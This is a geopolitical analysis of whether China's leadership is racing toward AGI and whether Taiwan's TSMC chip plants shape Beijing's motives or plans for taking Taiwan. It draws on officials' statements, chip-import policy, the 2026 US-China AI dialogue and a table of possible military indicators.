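Many founders of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI as freely as American founders do. The table uses statements that ChinaTalk collected in early 2025 and the DeepSeek founder's guess, in a 2024 interview, at when AGI will arrive.

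| Company | What its leader said | Is AGI near? | Would it be decisive between countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (Liang Wenfeng) | AGI is the company's destination | In two, five or ten years | He made no such claim |
| Moonshot AI (Yang Zhilin) | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years | Perhaps within ten years | He made no such claim |
| Zhipu AI (Tang Jie) | The company plans for AGI and aims to lead the world | No date | He wanted to lead, but didn't say that others would lose everything |
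| MiniMax (Yan Junjie) | The road to AGI is like the Long March | A long way off | He made no such claim |
| Alibaba (Eddie Wu) | AGI could do over 80% of what people can, and would create the world's largest industry | No date | The prize is economic |
| Baidu (Robin Li) | The best AI is far from AGI, and nobody knows how to get there | No | He made no such claim |

Wu went further in September 2025, when he said AGI was certain and superintelligence was Alibaba's final goal. Like the others, he was describing a business. Wages make up about half of the world's economic output, and he wanted Alibaba to sell machines that could do the work people are paid for.

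Founders also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles". ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) sent flowers when it opened. Qian argues that AGI has become a buzzword in Chinese business, so its popularity is weak evidence that anyone is racing. Liang is probably sincere, since DeepSeek has no outside investors to impress.

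It is less clear whether founders have persuaded anyone in power. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang, but the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. Li's annual report to parliament then promised more applications of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. An earlier premier had similarly courted Jack Ma of Alibaba in 2013, and within a decade the government had turned on Ma's companies.

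### The case that China isn't racing

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They point out that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation, and that interest groups with inside knowledge have exaggerated foreign threats before. They add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

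The lobbyists' motives don't show that they are wrong, and Beijing has its own reason to deny that there is a race, since doing so makes American export controls look unreasonable. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the ChinaTalk essay, so their paper is not fully independent of it. ChinaTalk judged that its Skeptic had the stronger case, particularly about government policy, but warned that this judgment applied only to the situation at the time and that a sudden concentration of resources would change it.

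Neither ChinaTalk nor Rendall's team sees any sign that China's leaders both expect AGI within a few years and think it would settle the contest with America. For Taiwan, this matters more than who invented the race. Rendall's team expect politicians anywhere to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it, which they say makes a preventive war less likely. They also warn that China may feel forced to race if it hears often enough that America is racing.

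Even if China isn't racing to build AGI, it might act against TSMC because it fears American AGI. But a government with that fear would surely also try to catch up, protect itself or make America stop, so we should see some sign of the fear in what China does.

### How far public words reveal private beliefs

In January 1955 the Chinese leadership secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. That same month, Mao told the Finnish ambassador that America's "small stack of atom bombs" could not destroy China, and he had been calling the bomb a paper tiger since 1946. Anyone judging by his public remarks would have concluded that he didn't think nuclear weapons were worth having.

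Xi's speeches deserve similar caution. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Jordan Schneider compares Xi's Shanghai speech to his 2017 speech at Davos, where he presented China as the defender of open trade. Within weeks of the Davos speech, China was punishing South Korea economically for accepting an American missile-defence system.

But the Party also uses public documents to run the country. Thousands of local officials read the AI Plus plan to find out what Beijing will reward them for. If the leadership wanted them to prepare for AGI, it would be odd to tell them to install chatbots in hospitals instead. A small secret project could start without public instructions to officials, as China's nuclear weapons program did. But it would still need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide, and American spy planes and satellites eventually found China's nuclear plants.

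Invented numbers show how much silence should count. Suppose we start by thinking it 20% likely that the leadership secretly holds the winner-take-all assumption. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it would still publish documents as ordinary as the real ones, and if it doesn't, a 90% chance. The documents then lower our estimate to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 12%.

This should change our view only modestly, because a government with something to hide might well write the same things. Behaviour that would set back a leadership that thought AGI was near and decisive is stronger evidence. The table compares what we would expect from such a leadership with what China has done.

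| | What a believer would probably do | What China has done |
|---|---|---|
| State money | Put most of it into a few AGI projects | Spread it over chips, robots, drones and many other things |
| Chips already in the country | Pool them in a few huge clusters | In early 2025 they were scattered among small clusters, and many stood idle |
| American chips | Buy as many as Washington allows | Discouraged companies from buying them |
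| The best models | Keep them secret | Companies gave many away, with Xi's approval |
| Laboratories | Merge them or put them under state control | Private companies compete with one another |
| Chip factories | Spend heavily on them | Spent heavily on them |

China's spending on chip factories is almost no evidence of how its leaders see AGI, because a government that had never heard of AGI would do the same. The scattering of China's AI chips is better evidence. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, so a shortage doesn't fully explain why nobody there had built one. Private spending was also low. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years, the most a private Chinese company had committed to AI infrastructure, but that came to $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024.

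China lets its companies publish their models' weights, which American laboratories can then download. Allowing this is weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese leaders don't see AGI as a race that one side wins. A company that is behind gives its rivals little they don't already have, and it gains users all over the world. If China took the lead and still published its best models, that would be much harder to reconcile with a belief that the winner gains a decisive advantage.

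### The Nvidia chips that China didn't buy

China's treatment of Nvidia is the most telling item in the table, because a Chinese AGI project would need compute most. Beijing limited imports of the H20 in 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Few Chinese buyers sought the stronger H200 in 2026. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Agree on Human Control for AI Military Decisions* reports that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of orders. He took this to mean that China was trying to build its own industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

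An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100. If Chinese companies add roughly half a million H100-equivalents of their own in 2026, buying 500,000 H200s would double the compute they add that year. Beijing is therefore giving up a great deal of compute now in the hope of building a stronger chip industry.

How long it would have to wait depends on how much the policy helps that industry. Suppose imports would bring in m chips a year. If China refuses them, its own factories make e more chips a year than they otherwise would, but only after k years. China then breaks even after

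t = ke / (e − m)

years. If m is 0.5 million, e is 1 million and k is three years, that takes six years. Refusing the chips would be a mistake for anyone who expected AGI to decide everything within three years, but could be sensible for someone planning for 2035. Schneider reads Beijing's choice this way too. China has often done without foreign goods for a while in order to make its own, he says, and that is bearable if you think you have time.

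Refusing Nvidia's chips may not help China much even in the long run. Huawei's prices rose in 2026 because it couldn't get enough memory, so it was already selling about as many chips as it could make. If the policy adds less to Chinese production than it takes away in imports (e smaller than m), China never makes up the loss.

Security is the best alternative explanation. American legislators have proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what else the chips might do. A leader who believed AGI would give one side a decisive advantage would be especially afraid to run China's most important project on chips that Washington might be able to switch off. But that leader would probably still buy American chips for everything else and save the Chinese ones for the project. Chinese companies similarly stockpiled foreign chipmaking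 machines while they still could.

American conditions, such as the limit on volume, also put buyers off, as did the risk that Washington would change its mind. But Chinese companies have bought smuggled Nvidia chips and rented others abroad, so they clearly want the compute, even if their government can wait for it.

In the invented example, suppose leaders who believe one side wins the race would have a 20% chance of discouraging imports like this, and any other leaders a 60% chance. The estimate would fall from 12% to about 4%. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and the calculation treats the documents and the imports as independent evidence, although one policy of self-reliance probably explains both. The imports should still count for more than any number of speeches about shared prosperity.

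### How Beijing reacted to the AI of 2026

In July 2026, within days of Xi's speech in Shanghai, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came closer to the best American models than many people in Washington had expected. Xi talked about open source and safety, and did not present the model as a sign that China was about to overtake America.

In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology, describes this in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* as his first known mention of that danger for AI in particular. In January he had warned a Politburo study session about losing control of future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that he means the same thing by "loss of control" as Western researchers do. The Party has long used "controllable" to refer to political control,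 cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology, and an essay in its main theoretical journal the day before the speech was about preserving human judgement.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in the same forum, thinks that Chinese officials used to ignore the risks of the most powerful models because China didn't have any, and began to take them seriously as Chinese models caught up. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with the head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, mentions national safety standards that cover loss of control. Officials can worry about these risks without believing that AGI would give one side a decisive advantage, but their concern does suggest that some people in Beijing now take very capable AI seriously. ChinaTalk's Believer similarly argues that Chinese scientists who fear AGI could wipe out humanity must think it is possible.

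Beijing may be starting to guard its best models. DigiChina cites media reports of possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open models, though Arcesati can't tell whether officials are worried about safety or about giving away Chinese know-how. If they restricted access to protect a lead over America, they would be acting more as if they were in a race.

Writers at ChinaTalk describe three things that could happen if a Chinese laboratory built a model like Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. The company might publish the model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The government might have it tested first and give trusted organisations early access. Or the state might take the model for itself, partly nationalise the company and release a weaker version to the public. Three of the writers put the chance of nationalisation at 15%. Moonshot's Kimi gave a figure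 of 45% when Schneider put the scenarios to AI models, but that isn't evidence of how likely nationalisation is.

Nationalisation would be the clearest sign yet that the leadership had changed its mind. Schneider and his colleague Aqib Zakaria think Beijing currently treats AI as a "normal technology" like the internet, and wants to spread it as widely as possible while taking care over security. Schneider adds that this assessment could look spectacularly wrong within three months, and he has no doubt the Chinese government could change course if a model frightened it.

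### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments began to talk about dangerous AI in 2026. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations that September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House a few days later, while Trump resisted new curbs.

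The summit produced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But Trump uses the term for AI in general, and China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Xi's reported agreement is therefore less remarkable than it would be if "super intelligence" had its usual meaning.

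In November Bessent told an American audience that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on the 19th, the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. It also reports that Trump gave a speech there rejecting any "globalist" regulation of AI.

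Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the promise Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports alongside Bessent's, is vaguer. In it, Xi calls only for cooperation against security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

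The new American rule on foreign data centres had come out three days before the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese account of the talks did not mention chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xi said the two sides should manage the disagreements they couldn't yet resolve. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* thinks Xi was trying to stop a spiral of further controls by staying on good terms with Trump. The economist advised against cutting off rare earths again because it would wreck the trade truce. A leader who thought America was about to gain permanent dominance would have little reason to value a truce that ran out in January.

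Xi's interest in the dialogue is harder to interpret. A country that feared losing a decisive race would want its rival to slow down, and might present this as concern for human control. But warning each other about accidents, comparing tests and keeping people in charge of weapons would hardly delay an American AGI project. If Xi feared such a project, he had good reason to ask for limits on the size of data centres or training runs, but neither government has reported that he did.

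## Do the chip plants figure in Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan?

China's leaders could want TSMC's plants even if they don't expect anyone to win a race to AGI, because advanced chips also go into phones, servers and weapons. If they wanted the plants enough to fight for them, signs of this might appear in Chinese laws and speeches, officials' comments about TSMC, or the PLA's preparations.

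### Beijing's stated reasons

The National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) calls Taiwan a question left over from the civil war of the late 1940s. Article 8 gives three conditions for using "non-peaceful means": separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, a major incident occurs that would lead to secession, or the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". In the official English version the state "shall" use force in these cases, but the Chinese word, *de*, means "may", so the law permits war but does not require it. The State Council and the Central Military Commission decide whether to use force and report to the legislature afterwards.

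None of the law's conditions concerns chips or any other industry. A leader who wanted a war over TSMC could still invoke the third, since Beijing alone decides when it applies. The law is therefore better evidence of how Beijing would justify a war than of why it would start one. Beijing has also changed its list. In a 2000 white paper, it threatened force if a foreign country occupied Taiwan, but the 2005 law omits that condition. TSMC was already the world's largest foundry in 2000, yet neither list includes losing access to its chips.

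Beijing published its most recent white paper on Taiwan in August 2022, eight days after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei. Kuan-chen Lee of a Taiwanese defence institute (李 2022, *從國台辦新聞發布看中共對台論述的持續與變遷（2019～2022）*) finds that the white paper links opposition to independence more closely with opposition to foreign interference than the two earlier ones did, and that it describes the benefits of unification at length. The white paper bases the case for unification on history, law and "national rejuvenation", Xi Jinping's name for China's return to greatness.

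Xi says the same in his speeches. In his New Year address for 2026, he spoke of a blood bond across the strait and an unstoppable trend towards reunification (Li, *Cooperation can boost cross-Strait integration*, 2026). On 12 November, the 160th birthday of the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen, he called resolving the Taiwan question an "unwavering historical mission" of the Party (*China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped*, 2026). He offered talks and did not mention force, though 29 Chinese military aircraft patrolled around the island that day. A Taiwanese government spokesman thought the wording on unification had not changed much. After Taiwan's local elections on 28 November, Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office repeated that no political change on the island could stop reunification (Global Times, *Political changes on Taiwan island cannot stop historical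 trend of reunification*, 2026).

Beijing's economic texts are a better place to look for chips than a speech about Sun Yat-sen, and chips do appear there. In October 2025 the Taiwan Affairs Office published three articles about life after unification. China Daily's *Benefits of reunification envisioned* (2025) summarises them and names integrated circuits, precision machinery and biotechnology as Taiwanese industries that would gain from working more closely with the mainland. In April 2026 a spokesman for the office predicted that the mainland's huge market and Taiwan's strengths in science, technology and talent would revive the island's economy (Internazionale's *China again touts benefits of union with Taiwan, Taipei rebuffs*, 2026).

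Beijing clearly knows what Taiwan's industry is worth. But it writes these texts to win over Taiwanese readers, and would hardly tell them that it wanted their best company for itself. The texts show that Chinese officials regard the plants as a prize, but they don't show much more than that.

### Chen Wenling's remark

The best-known Chinese statement about taking the plants comes from Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges. In a speech on 30 May 2022, she said that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" on China like those on Russia, "we must recover Taiwan", and that in rebuilding its supply chains "we must seize TSMC". Taipei Times (2022) carried Bloomberg's translation. She also complained that TSMC was hurrying to build six factories in America, and said China must not let all the goals of the transfer be achieved. At the time, TSMC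 had announced only one American factory.

In a longer translation by CCAS, an Indian research centre, she refers to TSMC and other companies that "originally belonged to China". TSMC never did, but the phrase suggests that she saw seizing it as recovering Chinese property.

She was speaking at a forum held by an institute at Renmin University in Beijing. The nationalist website Guancha published the transcript about a week later under the headline "We can't let TSMC move to the US", according to eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions says economist*. China's main economic planning agency oversees her research centre, so officials may well hear her advice on trade and industry, but she has no part in decisions about war. TSMC declined to comment, and the press reports contain no response from the Chinese government.

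Bloomberg's reporters found Chen's scenario hard to follow, as AJOT's *Top economist urges China to seize TSMC if US ramps up sanctions* also records. The West imposed its harshest sanctions on Russia only after it invaded Ukraine. If China had to invade Taiwan before it faced anything similar, the sanctions couldn't be its reason for invading. Chen probably had in mind sanctions that punished China for helping Russia, because elsewhere in the speech she urged China to support Russia openly and by every possible means, and Washington had been warning Beijing that spring not to help with the war.

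On that reading, the sanctions would cause the war, and TSMC would be one of its aims. The translated passages are about supply chains, not AI, and ChatGPT came out six months later. So the remark supports a version of the capture argument in which a country under embargo fights for supplies, as Japan did in 1941, but it doesn't support the claim that China would fight over AGI.

EeNews Europe suggests that Chen may have been answering "Broken Nest", the American proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants. The connection is possible but speculative, because she spoke about TSMC's move to America, not the destruction of its plants.

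A 2023 Chinese analysis, translated by CSIS, is closer to official policy. It recommends that China respond to American chip controls by using its power as the world's largest market and by concentrating resources on its own chip industry. No PLA plan for TSMC is public. PLA textbooks describe landings, blockades and missile strikes in general terms, so they don't reveal whether planners would spare a chip plant or target it.

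### What officials say about TSMC's move to America

The Taiwan Affairs Office, which speaks for the government, often talks about TSMC. When three Taiwanese industry figures warned in 2024 that the American CHIPS Act would undercut the company, spokesman Chen Binhua called the warning "not alarmist" (Beijing Review's *Warning of U.S. CHIPS Act's negative impact on TSMC 'not alarmist'*). A year later he said TSMC had become "a fat piece of meat on the chopping block" and accused Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) of welcoming its transformation into "USMC" (Global Times' *Taiwan affairs office responds to TSMC's US investment push*, 2025). In December 2025 he described the move abroad as a loss of Taiwan's "most valuable industrial assets" (Xinhua's *DPP authorities slammed for hollowing out Taiwan's industrial strengths*, 2025).

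The complaints continued in 2026. A January statement, translated by George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, accused America of the "economic plundering" of Taiwan after reports of a trade deal under which TSMC would build at least five more plants in Arizona. In July Chen Binhua called the company's American investment the DPP's "token of allegiance" to Washington. By then Taiwan's government had approved $44 billion for TSMC's American subsidiary, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026).

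These statements represent Beijing much better than one economist's speech does. They all present Taiwan as the victim and the DPP as the culprit. Beijing wants Taiwanese voters to turn against that party, so it would have good reason to make an issue of TSMC even if it had no interest in chips.

Chen Binhua also warned in 2024 that Taiwan was likely to be abandoned once it had lost its position in the industry, which is harder to explain as campaigning. If he is right, TSMC's departure would help Beijing by making America less willing to defend the island. A Chinese government that cared only about sovereignty might have kept quiet and let it happen. Beijing's objections suggest that it wants the plants to still be there when it takes over, or that it finds the issue too useful against the DPP to drop.

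Beijing's actions are better evidence of how much it wants the plants to stay in Taiwan than its complaints about the move. It has ways to put pressure on TSMC, which runs fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai and whose suppliers use rare earths from the mainland. But Beijing has not publicly threatened the fabs to keep TSMC from expanding in Arizona. When reports appeared that TSMC had asked suppliers to look for other sources of rare earths, the Taiwan Affairs Office denied them. It said China's controls were meant to "regulate exports", not prohibit them, according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*. A government desperate to keep the plants in Taiwan would probably have pressed harder.

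### What provokes a military response

China bombarded islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958, about 30 years before TSMC existed. Since then it has responded to some events with a show of force, but not to others. The table compares a few political events with a few that threatened China's access to chips.

| Date | What happened | How Beijing responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 1995 | Taiwan's president visited the United States | Missile tests near Taiwan and large exercises, lasting until March 1996 |
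| May 2020 | A new American rule cut Huawei off from TSMC | Protests, and more state money for SMIC |
| August 2022 | Pelosi visited Taipei | Missiles over Taiwan and exercises around it |
| October 2022 | America restricted sales of advanced AI chips and tools to China | A complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| May 2024 | Lai Ching-te of the DPP became Taiwan's president | Two days of exercises around the island |
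| June 2025 | Taiwan restricted chip exports to mainland companies | A promise of "firm measures" at a press briefing |
| November 2026 | Taiwan said it was considering tighter chip controls | Criticism, and a promise of self-reliance |

Global Times' *Mainland slams DPP for ‘selling out’ Taiwan amid US tariffs* reports the June 2025 response. In November 2026, Zhu Fenglian, another spokeswoman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, responded that attempts to contain China had never halted its progress and never would. Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026) added that China's AI computing capacity had grown by 146% in a year.

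The most useful case is the American rule of May 2020, which cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips within months. Huawei was China's leading technology company and one of TSMC's largest customers. If losing access to TSMC were likely to drive Beijing to war, Beijing would probably have threatened Taiwan with military force over the cutoff, but it made no such threat in public.

Exercises are a limited guide to China's motives, because China holds them partly to send a message about sovereignty. A government that planned to seize the fabs would also have reason not to draw attention to them. And the PLA operates near Taiwan so often that some of its activity will follow news about chips by chance. Still, chips have mattered greatly to China since 2020, and Beijing has had several opportunities to treat them as a military question.

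### How specialists rank the chips

Most specialists put chips low among Beijing's motives. A column in Taiwan News ranks keeping the Communist Party in power far above everything else, including Xi's prestige. It puts two motives next: breaking through the "first island chain", the line of America-friendly islands from Japan to the Philippines, and a belief that unification would restore China's greatness. Holding Taiwan would give China's submarines direct access to deep water from the island's east coast, and its navy could threaten the sea lanes that supply Japan and South Korea. Capturing the chip industry comes below all of these, if it is on the list at all.

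This ranking is one columnist's judgement, but there is a good reason for what it puts first. As the columnist points out, Xi could lose his position if an invasion failed. He seems unlikely to take that risk for a company's factories unless he thought China's whole future depended on them.

Collins and Erickson give industry a larger role than most. They think Xi's key objective would be to take political control of the island and capture much of its industry and technology intact. But they attribute Beijing's desire to end Taiwan's autonomy to "core political and informational motivations". Taiwan shows that a largely Chinese society can govern itself democratically, which is awkward for the Party. In their account, the plants mostly affect how China would try to take the island.

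Powers-Riggs and Bresnick concede that politics will matter most to Beijing, and the concession is more credible because it makes their article less alarming. They point out that the Party has staked its legitimacy on resolving the Taiwan question, and that a Party congress in late 2027 may be Xi's last as leader. AI would add another incentive, because a single attack could both achieve unification and hurt America's AI industry.

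The American intelligence assessment of March 2026 also stresses political and military considerations. Asked about it, Zhu Fenglian said that China would seek peaceful reunification but never promise to renounce force, Taiwan Security Monitor reports. She blamed the tension on the DPP and its foreign supporters, and did not discuss dates or plans.

Surveys and wargames are of limited use for judging Beijing's motives. In a survey published in January 2024, CSIS mainly asked 87 American and Taiwanese specialists how Beijing might use force and how soon. In the think tank's best-known wargame, from 2023, China invades in 2026. The players don't have to explain the invasion, so a game like this can show whether fabs would survive the fighting but not whether China attacked because of them.

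The specialists' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read the same speeches and laws, and none of the published work rests on access to what Xi says in private. If he changed his mind about chips, they could all be wrong.

### A reason to attack, a reason to wait, or part of the plan

There is little evidence that chips give Beijing a reason to attack. It consists of Chen Wenling's conditional remark and some official praise for Taiwan's industry. Beijing's mild response to losing TSMC's chips and its decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips are evidence against the idea. China's heavy spending on SMIC doesn't settle the question, because a government that planned to seize TSMC's plants would still want its own in case the war wrecked TSMC's.

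A defender of the denial version can fairly reply that all this evidence comes from a period when Chinese leaders didn't fear American AI. The evidence makes it unlikely that chips were a reason to attack in 2026, but it can't rule out that they would become one if an American AI breakthrough frightened Beijing.

**There is better evidence that chips make Beijing cautious.** After Pelosi's visit in August 2022, China stopped buying Taiwanese citrus fruit and some fish, and stopped selling natural sand to Taiwan. But it kept buying Taiwan's chips, by far the island's most valuable export, because Chinese factories needed them. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, thinks the chips help protect Taiwan by making it indispensable, as do its example as a democracy and its cybersecurity alliances (Tang).

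But a government that won't ban chips in a trade dispute might still accept losing them in a war, as Defense Priorities argues. By not banning chips in 2022, Beijing gave up only a chance to punish Taiwan more severely. So Taiwan's chip industry probably limits China's economic pressure in peacetime more than it deters an invasion.

**Chips almost certainly affect how China would attack.** TSMC's main plants stand on the west coast, near the largest cities and many of the ports an invader would want. Any serious planner would have to decide whether to bomb them, seize them or avoid them. Article 9 of China's Anti-Secession Law requires the state to do its utmost to protect civilians' lives and property. The law doesn't guarantee restraint, but it is consistent with Collins and Erickson's view that Beijing would want the island's industry intact.

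If Beijing wanted to keep the plants working, a blockade or a political settlement under threat would be more attractive than heavy bombardment. These methods would also kill fewer people and might keep America out of the war, so a blockade wouldn't by itself show that China was thinking of TSMC.

Chips are less certain to affect when China would attack. Chen Wenling wanted China to act before TSMC had moved too much to America, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a similar window for hurting American AI. But Beijing has let the move continue for years without using the economic pressure it could have applied. Taiwan's 2028 election and the state of the PLA are much more likely to determine the timing.

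### Signs of a war plan built around chips

Some preparations would make sense mainly for a country that meant to take the plants or shut them down. The table lists the ones most useful as evidence of that intent, with the best alternative explanation for each.

| What China might do | What it would suggest | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Collect spare parts and special chemicals for EUV machines | Capture | Chinese engineers are copying the machines |
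| Train soldiers and chip engineers together to secure a fab | Capture | The PLA is preparing to protect all kinds of industry |
| Promise TSMC's staff their jobs, pay and safety after unification | Capture | Beijing wants to weaken Taiwanese resistance |
| Let food and fuel into Taiwan but stop flights carrying chips | Denial | Chips are Taiwan's main export, so stopping them hurts most |
| Stockpile a year's supply of ordinary Taiwanese chips | Denial | Companies expect new export controls |
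| Raise the PLA's readiness after American AI advances instead of Taiwanese elections | Fear of American AI | Coincidence, unless it happens repeatedly |

A large Chinese stockpile of spare parts for EUV machines would be especially strong evidence that Beijing planned to run TSMC's machines. No Chinese chipmaker has been able to buy an EUV machine from ASML, so China would have little other use for a large stock of the parts that wear out in daily use. Engineers who only wanted to study the parts would need a few of each. A stockpile of photoresist for older machines would be much weaker evidence, because SMIC uses it every day and has to prepare for an embargo.

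Recruiting Taiwanese engineers is weak evidence of a plan to capture the plants, although people often cite it. Chinese chipmakers have hired them for years to work on the mainland. A government that expected to run TSMC's fabs soon would want the engineers to stay where they were, since nobody else could operate the lines as well. Secret efforts to persuade staff to remain at their posts during an invasion would be far more worrying.

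Beijing would also have to reassure such people, but it has recently done the opposite. In June 2024 it cited the Anti-Secession Law in announcing rules for punishing leaders and advocates of Taiwanese independence as criminals, according to CSIS's *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*. That October it imposed penalties on Robert Tsao, the founder of Taiwan's second-largest foundry, UMC, who had paid for civil-defence training. Engineers who share his politics now have a reason to leave before Chinese troops arrive. Beijing seems to have cared more about deterring supporters of independence than about keeping the chip industry's goodwill.

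Most military preparations would be secret, and only intelligence agencies could hope to see target lists or orders to spare a particular building, but training is sometimes visible. In 2015 Chinese state television showed soldiers at a base in Inner Mongolia attacking a building that closely resembled Taiwan's Presidential Office, which fits a plan to overthrow the government. A copy of a fab there would be strong evidence that the PLA had been told to take one undamaged.
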